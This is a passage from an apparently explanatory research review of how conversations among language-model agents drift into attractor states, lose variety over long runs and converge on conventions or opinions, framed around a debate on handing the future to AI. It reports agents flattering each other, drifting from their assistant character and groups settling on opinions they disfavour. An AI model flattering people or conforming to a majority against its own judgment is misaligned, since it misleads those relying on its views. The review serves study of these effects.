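| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | |

Claude Haiku moved least and had positive dominance over all five of its partners, although the difference from Qwen is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. But its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so this doesn't show whether it would move as much with other models.

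The pull is also biased upward. Each reply has quirks that appear in neither the model's other replies nor the partner's. Even if a model ignored its partner, its reply in the mixed debate would lack the quirks of its self-play reply, and the formula would count that difference as movement toward the partner. The bias is larger for models whose replies vary more. If GPT-4.1 nano's replies varied as much between repeated debates on one topic as between topics, the bias alone could give it a pull of up to about 0.55, so its malleability may be partly an artifact.

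The evidence for Claude Haiku's dominance is stronger. Haiku's replies vary more than those of Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, so the bias should make Haiku look like the more malleable model in those pairings, yet it dominated both by about 0.5.

These experiments suggest that mixing several models in a succession debate may not stop a single model's attractor state from determining the result, because the mixture may settle near whichever model moves least. A model's resistance to movement is not a sign of better judgment. Mixing models also did little to take the debates in new directions. On average, models moved 0.82 of the distance between the two models' usual replies in directions that led neither toward nor away from their partner's usual reply, but ordinary differences between topics would produce a figure of 0.75.

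### Shared style and separate opinions

To find out what the regions correspond to in the text, Ko and Geiping had a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.33 when it debated itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. Its partners also made more such comments than when they debated themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen instead made their partners more flattering.

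One debate about banning cell phones shows how Haiku's habit spread. Haiku noted that the two agents had reached a strong consensus and reasonably asked whether they had "actually stress-tested" it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the "critical metacognitive insight" and agreed that they might only be reinforcing each other. Haiku later described their pattern: Gemini would state a position, Haiku would complicate it, Gemini would absorb the complication, and the discussion would become more abstract. Gemini agreed with that too. Noticing the problem had become part of the routine and did not bring back the disagreement.

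In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up thanking each other in nearly identical sentences. Copies of Nemotron repeated slogans, and copies of GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing the same generic advice about responsible students. A debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 ended with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." These messages resemble the "spiritual bliss" pattern, which Anthropic no longer found in its own tests of the 4.5 generation. This is only one selected example, but it suggests that the tendency may have weakened rather than disappeared.

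Most debates became friendlier and less argumentative. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of argument spent on rebuttal fell from 16 to 6 percent. The score for relying on logic and evidence over feeling fell from 0.41 to −0.19. Vocabulary also became less varied. The overlap in wording between consecutive messages, where 1 means identical, rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 in GPT, Gemini and Nemotron conversations, but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

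Opinions followed a different pattern. After every turn, the agents rated their agreement with six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents mostly moved toward neutral, whichever side they had started on. Some GPT agents that had to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Grok's messages could become similar to its partner's while the two still disagreed. If twelve agents in a succession debate have come to write alike, asking each of them privately what it thinks could therefore help show whether they agree.

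When the agents had neutral roles and debated copies of themselves, each model settled at its own average level of support for the proposals. Grok's was relatively high, and Claude Haiku's was slightly below the midpoint. These averages combine unrelated proposals, such as animal testing, free college and the death penalty, so a high average might reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. The models' opinions did not become steadily more extreme.

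### Why models have attractor states

In *The Claude bliss attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander proposed that conversation amplifies small biases. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy of the model reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If each message were 5 percent warmer than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as warm as the first. The steady rise in agreement and positive feeling in Ko and Geiping's debates fits this account. However, opinions in their neutral self-play debates settled at moderate levels, when amplification should have kept them growing. Amplification also doesn't easily explain why long messages about philosophy give way to silence, since silence is not a stronger version of those messages.

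Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which a user kept typing "hi", suggest that this kind of drift doesn't require a second model. After about seven confused turns, the model usually began an elaborate story or a series of jokes and made it more extravagant over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi". The user's messages never became more intense, so the model had only its own earlier replies to amplify.

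In *The void* (2025), nostalgebraist offered a different explanation. Developers train a language model to play an assistant but never fully specify the character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. When there is no human to assist, little remains to determine how the assistant should behave. This would explain why conversations without a task lose direction, and why spiritual bliss was less common when the models had a task. But amplification could also explain the effect of a task, because messages about practical work give the copies less warmth to build on.

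Ko and Geiping's debates partly test nostalgebraist's explanation that a model drifts because its character is poorly defined. If that is right, giving the model a definite role should reduce the drift. The models reached characteristic regions with both neutral and opposing roles. However, an opposing role was little more than a sentence or two about what the agent believed, which may be too little to define a character. A proper test would use detailed characters with histories and commitments. Even those might not stay stable, since instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable in an experiment by Baltaji and colleagues (2024), which Ko and Geiping review.

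In *The assistant axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to its usual assistant character, and found that models drift along it during long conversations. The drift was particularly common when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or involved a vulnerable user. This matches the order of events in Claude Opus 4's conversations, which turned to consciousness before they became spiritual. It also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, since a model should drift easily from a poorly defined character.

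Drift along the assistant axis, away from the assistant character, is a plausible explanation for messages about cosmic unity, but it can't explain every attractor state. When GPT-4o mini keeps thanking its partner for a commendable commitment to students, it sounds like an exaggerated assistant, so amplification is a better explanation.

Repetition may also have a simpler cause. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions of it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to self-reinforcing next-token prediction, in which text already in the context makes similar text more likely. This effect requires neither a conversation partner nor an unstable character. It could explain why two copies of a model keep exchanging emoji once they have started, but not why Claude Opus 4 discussed consciousness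 and gratitude first.

The evidence therefore suggests that what makes conversations get stuck is different from what determines the content they get stuck on. Conversations probably get stuck because the agents have no goal, cannot leave and keep reading their own repetitions. The experiment in which the Claude copies could leave is the best evidence that being unable to leave matters, because it changed only that condition and most of the conversations ended before the spiritual phase. The content depends on how developers trained the model, since it changed from one Claude generation to the next. In the political debates described earlier, retraining a model also changed where its agents ended up. Nobody has shown which part of the training is responsible.

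Better experiments could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers could test amplification by pairing a model with a partner whose messages stay equally warm throughout. If the conversation still became blissful, mutual amplification would not be the main cause. They could test Lu and colleagues' explanation by keeping a model's activations close to its usual assistant character and checking whether the spiritual phase still occurred. Anthropic could run the second test on Claude Opus 4, but outsiders would need a model whose weights are public.

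Debates about AI succession may drift more than debates on other topics because they invite the agents to discuss what AI minds are like and whether they have experiences of value. Claude Opus 4's conversations turned to this subject before they reached spiritual bliss, and Lu and colleagues found the most drift on subjects of this kind. None of Ko and Geiping's 20 topics was about AI, so their results may understate how far a succession debate would drift. Researchers could test this by having the same agents debate handing the future to AI systems and, separately, handing it to a distant human society, then measuring which debate leaves its topic sooner.

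## Loss of variety over hundreds of rounds

Most of the conversations described so far lasted 50 turns or fewer, far short of a succession debate of 1,000 rounds. A simpler process, in which a language model keeps rewriting its own text, is a useful starting point for seeing how variety might disappear over a longer period.

### Paraphrase cycles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. A long sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon alternated between two similar groups of them. In one example, about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o mini wrote of a majority "dominating the minority" in round 7, "overpowering" it in round 8, and "dominating" it again in round 9.

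If *T*ᵢ is the paraphrase from round *i*, and *d* is roughly the share of characters one must change to turn one text into another, the strength of the cycle is

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂).

Perfect alternation gives a score of τ = 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. A direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68, which would give a score of only 0.32.

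A model that always paraphrased a given text in the same way would eventually enter a cycle, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length, but this doesn't explain why the cycle is so short. A paraphrase must differ from its source, so the shortest possible cycle has two texts, and the model stays in it once each text is the other's most likely paraphrase. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous text, so that the new version had to differ from two texts, the cycle grew to three texts.

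The cycles persisted through most of Wang and colleagues' attempts to break them, including switching between models or prompts from round to round. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after every round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Translating a text back and forth between two languages also produced a cycle. However, the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which favors repetition. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles. A paraphrase must also preserve meaning, so the task left no room for new ideas.

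### Retelling chains and repetition loops

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built chains of 50 agents, in which each agent received the previous agent's text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, on 20 starting texts, and measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

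For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The slope *s* is the share of an initial difference that remains after the chain. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain would move every text toward the value *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2 for positivity, measured from −1 to 1. A gloomy text at −0.5 then ends at 0.20, and a cheerful one at 0.9 ends at 0.48. After a second chain they would be at 0.34 and 0.40, close to the attractor at 0.375.

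Toxicity had the strongest attractors and usually fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The attraction was strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A single reply also predicted long-run toxicity poorly. When the agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine retellings Llama's were much less toxic. In a succession debate, an angry objection might become polite after a few rounds of summary, though the experiment did not test whether the summaries would keep its reasons.

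Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is limited evidence of a pull in one direction, because a process that forgot the starting text would also have a slope near zero and therefore count as a strong attractor. An agent that continues a story replaces the text it received, so some of the difference between tasks may be due to forgetting. The rapid disappearance of toxic language is better evidence of a pull.

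Pairs of models that read only each other's latest text can get stuck more visibly. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* reports that 35 of 50 conversations became repetitive within 25 turns. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a list of local places the writer liked to visit, including the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. The models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They received no instructions and could write only 50 tokens at a time. Current assistants that can read the whole conversation may repeat themselves less obviously.

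### Three agents for 1,000 rounds

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations. The researchers told three copies of a model that they were in an infinite space without rules and could do anything they wanted. The copies spoke in random order, wrote up to 200 tokens per turn, and had a memory store that supplied relevant earlier messages. The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used five more models in shorter experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 are newer than most models in earlier experiments, but less capable than the best models of December 2026.

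Kong and colleagues divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block's text into an embedding. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They used five main measures of variety:

- Vocabulary is the number of different words used since the start of the run.
- Distance from the opening is the cosine distance between a block and the first block of the same run.
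- Step size is the cosine distance between neighboring blocks.
- Distance between runs is the average cosine distance between blocks from the same point in different runs of one model.
- The Vendi score estimates how many distinct passages a collection amounts to, as a share of its size. Ten identical passages score 0.1, ten unrelated ones score 1, and two unrelated groups of five identical passages score 0.2.

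The agents kept introducing new words, about seven per 1,000 even in the last 200 rounds. But the distance from the opening soon leveled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds, and the distance between runs also stayed low. The Vendi score fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. Kong and colleagues call this combination of growing vocabulary and narrowing meaning semantic collapse.

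"Collapse" is a strong word for these figures. The Vendi score fell by less than 3 percent, and it was calculated from fragments of only 16 tokens, which are too short to contain most arguments. The distance from the opening rose at first and then leveled off. That doesn't establish narrowing either, since a conversation that jumped to a random subject every ten rounds would also stay at a roughly constant distance from where it began.

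Two further analyses give better evidence of narrowing. One used a topic model, which identifies topics from words that tend to occur together and doesn't rely on embeddings. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and the result held when the topic model's settings were changed. The other analysis gave a file compression program the preceding transcript and found that it shrank later blocks more than earlier ones. The program compressed blocks better with the run's own history than with the history of another run by the same model, so the agents were increasingly reusing material from their own conversation.

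The models remained distinguishable despite the narrowing. A classifier trained on shorter conversations identified which model had produced a round of text 97 percent of the time, consistent with the characteristic endpoints that Ko and Geiping found in 20-turn debates. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted toward collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 drifted toward individualist language. All four asked more questions and asserted less. The researchers measured these shifts with hand-picked pairs of opposites, such as "autonomy" and "conformity", so the measurements are better evidence of the models' wording than of their values.

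A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds of a run predicted fairly well how far the run would be from its first round near the end, with an average error of 0.06. All three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra ended farther away than predicted, by 0.10 on average, but three runs are too few to tell whether stronger models keep drifting for longer.

### Comparison with Reddit discussions

To test whether human discussions lose variety in the same way, Kong and colleagues took six open-ended questions from a Reddit forum and gave them to groups of three agents. They then compared 20,000 tokens of human and model discussion.

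| Measure | Reddit users | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the opening | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Vendi score | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Change in Vendi score from early to late | +0.025 | −0.015 |

A set of 20 human passages was about as varied as 11 unrelated passages, as measured by the Vendi score, while a set of 20 model passages was about as varied as five. The difference appeared for all six questions.

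Most of this difference was present from the start of the conversations. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the second human message was at a distance of 0.69 from the first, compared with 0.28 for the models. By message 92, the distances were 0.75 and 0.46. The gap had shrunk from 0.41 to 0.29, whereas it should have grown if the models were steadily losing variety that people keep.

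One likely reason is that a Reddit thread has many contributors with different lives, who can answer the original question without reading one another. Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, which reduced the difference in distance from 0.14 to 0.13 and the difference in Vendi score from 0.31 to 0.23. But every model discussion had three agents, so the adjustment relies on an assumption about how variety increases with the number of speakers. A fairer comparison would be with three people talking for the same length of time, who might also return to their favorite subjects.

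### Thirteen attempted remedies

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in three runs of 200 rounds per model. The table shows which changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Intervention | Distance from the opening | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures from 0 to 2 | Fell in one of four models | Fell in two of four models |
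| Replies of up to 1,500 tokens | No clear change | Fell in three of four models |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | No clear change | Fell |
| No long-term memory | No increase | Fell |
| More varied selection of memories | No clear change | Fell in two of four models |
| Six other kinds of prompt | Fell under some prompts | Fell under some prompts |
| Three different models together | No clear change | Fell |
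| Two models with weaker safety training | No clear change | Fell in one of two models |
| Less sycophancy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Training for diversity | Jumped early, then no clear change | Rose |
| One, five or ten agents | No clear change | Fell in several comparisons |
| Two other conversation frameworks | No clear change | Fell in three of eight comparisons |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | No clear change | No clear change |

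Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favors likely tokens. A token that is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only three times as likely at temperature 2. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary 36 times as large, but its distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The transcripts at temperature 2 are mostly gibberish, and blocks of gibberish probably have similar embeddings, which would explain the fall in distance. Moderate temperatures had no consistent effect.

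The changes to memory and decoding may have failed because the agents could still reuse old material. An agent without long-term memory could still read recent messages. The penalty for resembling earlier messages covered at most six messages from the previous three rounds, so the agents could return to anything older. Inserting unrelated text shifted the conversation only briefly, and the software did not save that text to the agents' memory. Because the text was unrelated, the test doesn't show whether relevant documents or human comments would keep a debate open.

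Adding speakers did not reliably add variety. A group with one agent each from GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 ended up at a distance of 0.25 from the opening, between the distances for the separate models. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. The test with ten agents lasted only 30 rounds, so it is weak evidence about long conversations.

To reduce sycophancy, Kong and colleagues altered the activations of Llama-3-8B along a direction associated with agreeing with a user's stated views. The model's preference for answers that agree with the user fell by 58 percent, and it became so contrary that it began a reply about whether 2 + 2 = 4 with "No". Conversations among the altered agents still leveled off as before, so sycophancy is unlikely to be the main cause of the leveling off in this setting. However, these agents had no question to discuss and therefore few opinions to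 defer to. Sycophancy could matter much more in a debate between supporters and opponents of AI succession.

Training Qwen-7B for diversity was the most revealing failure. The researchers rewarded it for writing messages whose embeddings were far from those of recent messages, the opening rounds and the other agents' replies. The agents began to write nonsense, such as "next step" repeated in a mixture of languages. The nonsense differed from run to run, so the distance between runs rose significantly. This was the only intervention that raised a diversity score, and it did so without producing any ideas, which is a good reason not to treat distance between embeddings as variety of thought.

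Distance from the opening also can't distinguish a loss of variety from staying on topic. One prompt had the agents brainstorm research ideas as an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" who preserved minority ideas. Their distance from the opening was lower than under the standard prompt in all four models, and significantly lower in two. The roles may have failed to keep ideas varied, but agents told to discuss research will also naturally stay closer to their starting subject than agents told to do whatever they like.

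With only three runs per condition, the experiments could also have missed useful effects. Individual conversations vary so much that Simhi and colleagues could find regular patterns only by combining many of them. In AutoGen, one of the alternative frameworks, Phi-4's distance from the opening rose by an estimated 0.20, about as much as the average distance in the 1,000-round runs, but the increase was not statistically significant. A prompt that forbade the agents to repeat earlier themes raised the distance in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but no individual increase was significant. Kong and colleagues accept that other versions of these interventions might work, but their results show that none of the 13 is an easy and dependable fix.

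### Copying from the transcript

Kong and colleagues favor the explanation that models retrieve and repeat patterns from the text they have already written. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is choosing the next token. Some of these, called induction heads, make a model more likely to continue a phrase as it continued before. If a debate has often used the phrase "gardeners of the stars", an induction head makes "stars" more likely after "gardeners of the". Each new copy then adds another example of the pattern for later rounds.

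To look for this process, the researchers ran transcripts through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activity of its attention heads. They examined 759 places where a token had appeared earlier and one continuation had dominated. The model ranked that continuation first in 61 percent of cases and on average gave it about 50 times the probability of continuations that were less common in the transcript. The more the induction heads attended to earlier uses of the dominant continuation, the more the model favored it. This attention became slightly stronger over the conversation.

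These findings fit the explanation but don't establish it. The usual continuation of a phrase is often the most natural one, so any competent model should produce it often, even in conversations that stay varied. Kong and colleagues also found that 92 percent of the words that were common early in a conversation survived to the end of 200 rounds, compared with 17 percent of the rare ones. But a word used only once is unlikely to recur in human conversation either. A direct test would weaken the induction heads during a conversation and check whether the conversation narrowed less, although weakening them might also make the agents worse at following an argument.

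The single-agent experiment supports the idea that a model's own text is enough to keep it from drifting further. The agent read only its own earlier messages, but its distance from the opening rose and leveled off much as it did in groups of three. Agreement between agents can't have caused that. The paraphrase cycles, in which one model rewrites its own text, also fit this explanation. If it is right, a succession debate could become repetitive even if all twelve agents were stubborn and independent, because they kept reading the same growing transcript.

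### Staying on a topic

All the 1,000-round runs lacked a topic and a goal, so it is unclear how far their results apply to a debate with a question to answer. Such a debate should narrow as the agents settle side issues and concentrate on their remaining disagreements. If the twelve agents began with ten objections to AI succession and answered eight of them well, the later rounds would cover fewer topics because the debate had progressed. A topic model might show the same decline if the agents had forgotten those eight objections.

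Embeddings can't settle this either. Kong and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. Their ratings correlated strongly with the distances (−0.86 and −0.72), which shows that the distances reflect overall meaning. But two passages about consent could have very similar embeddings even if the second exposed a fatal flaw in the first or added a "not" that changed the argument.

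An experiment with set topics gave a partly different result. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write proposals. As a discussion went on, the average position of its ideas in embedding space changed less and less, but the ideas spread out more widely around it. The agents had settled on a general direction and were exploring variations on it. This is closer to what a good debate should produce, although the pattern may not last for hundreds of rounds.

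Lack of variety between discussions was a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues ran 50 separate discussions of each topic and measured the effective number of distinct proposals. This number was 8.1 for groups of agents playing junior researchers but only 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields, although the experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality. Increasing the group from three to seven agents raised the effective number only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

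Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety more to the structure of the interaction than to the models, because the same models produced more varied proposals in some kinds of group than in others. Kong and colleagues' result with a single agent suggests that a conversation can settle without interaction. The two findings are compatible if reading a shared history narrows what agents write and some group structures narrow it further. Organizers of a succession debate may therefore be able to preserve some variety by changing how the agents work together, but they can't assume that 50 separate debates will explore close to 50 different lines of thought.

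## How opinions and conventions spread in groups of agents

In a debate about AI succession, the arguments, the other agents' opinions and the model's own leaning would all influence an agent at once. Experiments with arbitrary choices remove the influence of arguments. No letter of the alphabet makes a better name than another, so if groups of agents keep agreeing on the same letter, the cause must be the agents themselves or how they interact.

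### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions and did not know it belonged to a group. Even so, the groups settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

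Groups converged on some letters far more often than others. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this. When the list contained the whole alphabet, most agents picked A on their first turn, and the groups converged on A. But groups also favored one letter when the only options were Q and M, even though single agents with no history chose the two about equally often.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in Llama-3.1-70B. An agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and an agent that had failed almost always switched to its partner's letter. Neither habit favors Q or M, but agents favored M after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56 percent of the time, and further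 interactions reinforced the lead.

Each agent therefore had the bias from the start, but it appeared only in agents with certain histories. For the same reason, a long debate among copies of a model could lean to one side on AI succession even if a developer had asked the model about it in a thousand fresh conversations and found it neutral.

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it normally kept using it. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2 percent for Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent for Llama-2-70B. Groups also took more committed agents to convert when they had agreed on the letter that groups tended to favor. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. The figures don't rank the models reliably, since the Llama-3-70B agents remembered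 only three interactions. They also come from a game in which agents lose points for disagreeing. In a succession debate, the other participants would face no such penalty for disagreeing with a stubborn persona.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognize the naming game from their training data and repeat its known result. The naming-game researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the bias differs between models, which memorized results can't easily explain. Knowing the game also gives an agent no reason to return to M more readily than to Q, so the objection is weaker against the bias than against the finding that groups agree at all. That agreement is unsurprising anyway, because the instructions reward matching.

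### Chance and bias in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible short history in a two-word naming game, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

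In small groups, chance often decided which word the agents settled on, but the outcome became more predictable as the groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

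A simple calculation shows why size has this effect. Suppose agents change their minds one at a time, and each change is 5 percent more likely to go toward A than toward B. Starting from an even split, a group of *N* agents becomes unanimous for A with probability

1 / (1 + 1.05^(−*N*/2)).

This is 56 percent for ten agents, 92 percent for 100 and almost 100 percent for 1,000. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes the same transition, from a consensus decided by chance to one decided by a weak bias that the group amplifies. It finds that the transition also depends on how much the agents communicate and how quickly they adapt. Adding agents to a succession debate would therefore make its verdict more repeatable without making it better supported.

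### Consensus among 1,000 agents

In the naming game, agents have a reason to agree. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a 2024 preprint by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, describes an experiment in which agents have no such reason. Science Advances published the study in 2026, and Öz describes it in an August 2026 news article, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The study covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Half the agents began with one meaningless option and half with another. The software then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which option it would support. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory.

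Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks that option is close to

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60 percent of the group support an option, then *m* = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 picks that option 60 percent of the time, which about matches the option's share of support. An agent with β = 3 picks it 77 percent of the time, so small leads grow.

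Unanimity requires a stronger force, β, in a larger group. When everyone agrees, each agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). For fewer than one of *N* agents to dissent per round on average, *N* × e^(−2β) must be below 1, so β must exceed half the natural logarithm of *N*. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which unanimity was extremely unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The preprint's evidence for the largest groups is limited. GPT-4 Turbo's result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues inferred that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit was above 1,000 because its measured majority force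 was still well above the threshold, but they did not observe 1,000 copies reaching agreement.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the critical size is a limit of perception. Agents recognize a strong majority in a list of any length but lose track of a weak majority in a long one. However, the preprint found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. Agents may be able to count a majority when asked but not use the count when they choose.

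In this experiment, more capable models followed the majority more reliably. This may be compatible with the finding that larger models conformed less on reasoning questions. Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless, as they were here, so a good model might do it in that case and resist when it knows the answer. The experiment can't show whether the same models would resist a majority on a moral question.

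The researchers used meaningless labels because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No", and randomly swapping the two labels did not remove this preference. The preference could bias a yes-or-no vote on succession, as could the tendency to agree with any statement.

### Groups that settle on a view they disfavor

When the options mean something, the agents' own preferences also matter. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a bias *h* to the formula:

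P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent picks its favored opinion 60 percent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 3 percent of the time when they all oppose it. A group of such agents can therefore stay with either opinion. If the bias *h* is much stronger, only the favored opinion is stable.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always came to support self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started out supporting biological sex classification, nearly all groups kept that opinion. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy wherever they started. According to the formula, a group could get stuck on the opinion it disfavored for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 percent with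 Gemini and about 30 percent with ChatGPT. Temporarily adding agents that never changed their opinion could also permanently change a group's opinion. In all these experiments, the models' reasoning was switched off or set to a minimum, and the agents saw only a list of opinions, so they had little to go on besides the majority.

When agents exchange written messages, the group's final opinion may depend less on its opening opinions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that such groups usually reached consensus, and that the opinion they reached depended strongly on the topic and the model's biases but hardly on the opening opinions. The formula predicts this when bias is strong compared with the majority force, although the written reasons may also have made a difference. Who wrote to whom mainly affected how fast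 the groups reached consensus.

Neither study supports the classical assumption that a group ends up at some average of its members' opening views. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that averaging predicts single steps reasonably well but predicts the wrong final opinion for the group. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that, in a game with competing incentives to choose red or blue, letting neighbors communicate made agreement harder for most of the open models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that mixing different agents can help a group avoid a biased consensus.

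### Social pressure in 10,000 communities

For several years, researchers have simulated how opinions spread through networks of language models. An early example is *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents* (Chuang and colleagues, 2024). *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on how agents combine reasons with social ties. The experiment covered about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages, and used GPT-4o mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

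Each community discussed either a competition mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to agree or disagree with. For politics, the agents had personas based on survey profiles of real people. For mathematics, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. In every round, an agent sent its neighbors a two-sentence message giving its position and one reason. It then read their messages and voted five times. Its opinion was the average of those votes on a scale from −1 to +1.

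The experimenters made every tie between two agents either friendly or unfriendly. An agent received messages from friendly neighbors under a heading for sources it tended to agree with, and messages from unfriendly neighbors under a heading for sources it tended to disagree with. It saw only the latest messages.

El and colleagues describe these communities with an equation from the physics of magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on which side agent *i* is on. Let *J*ᵢⱼ be +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie, and let *g*ᵢ be the agent's own leaning on the question. The total social pressure is

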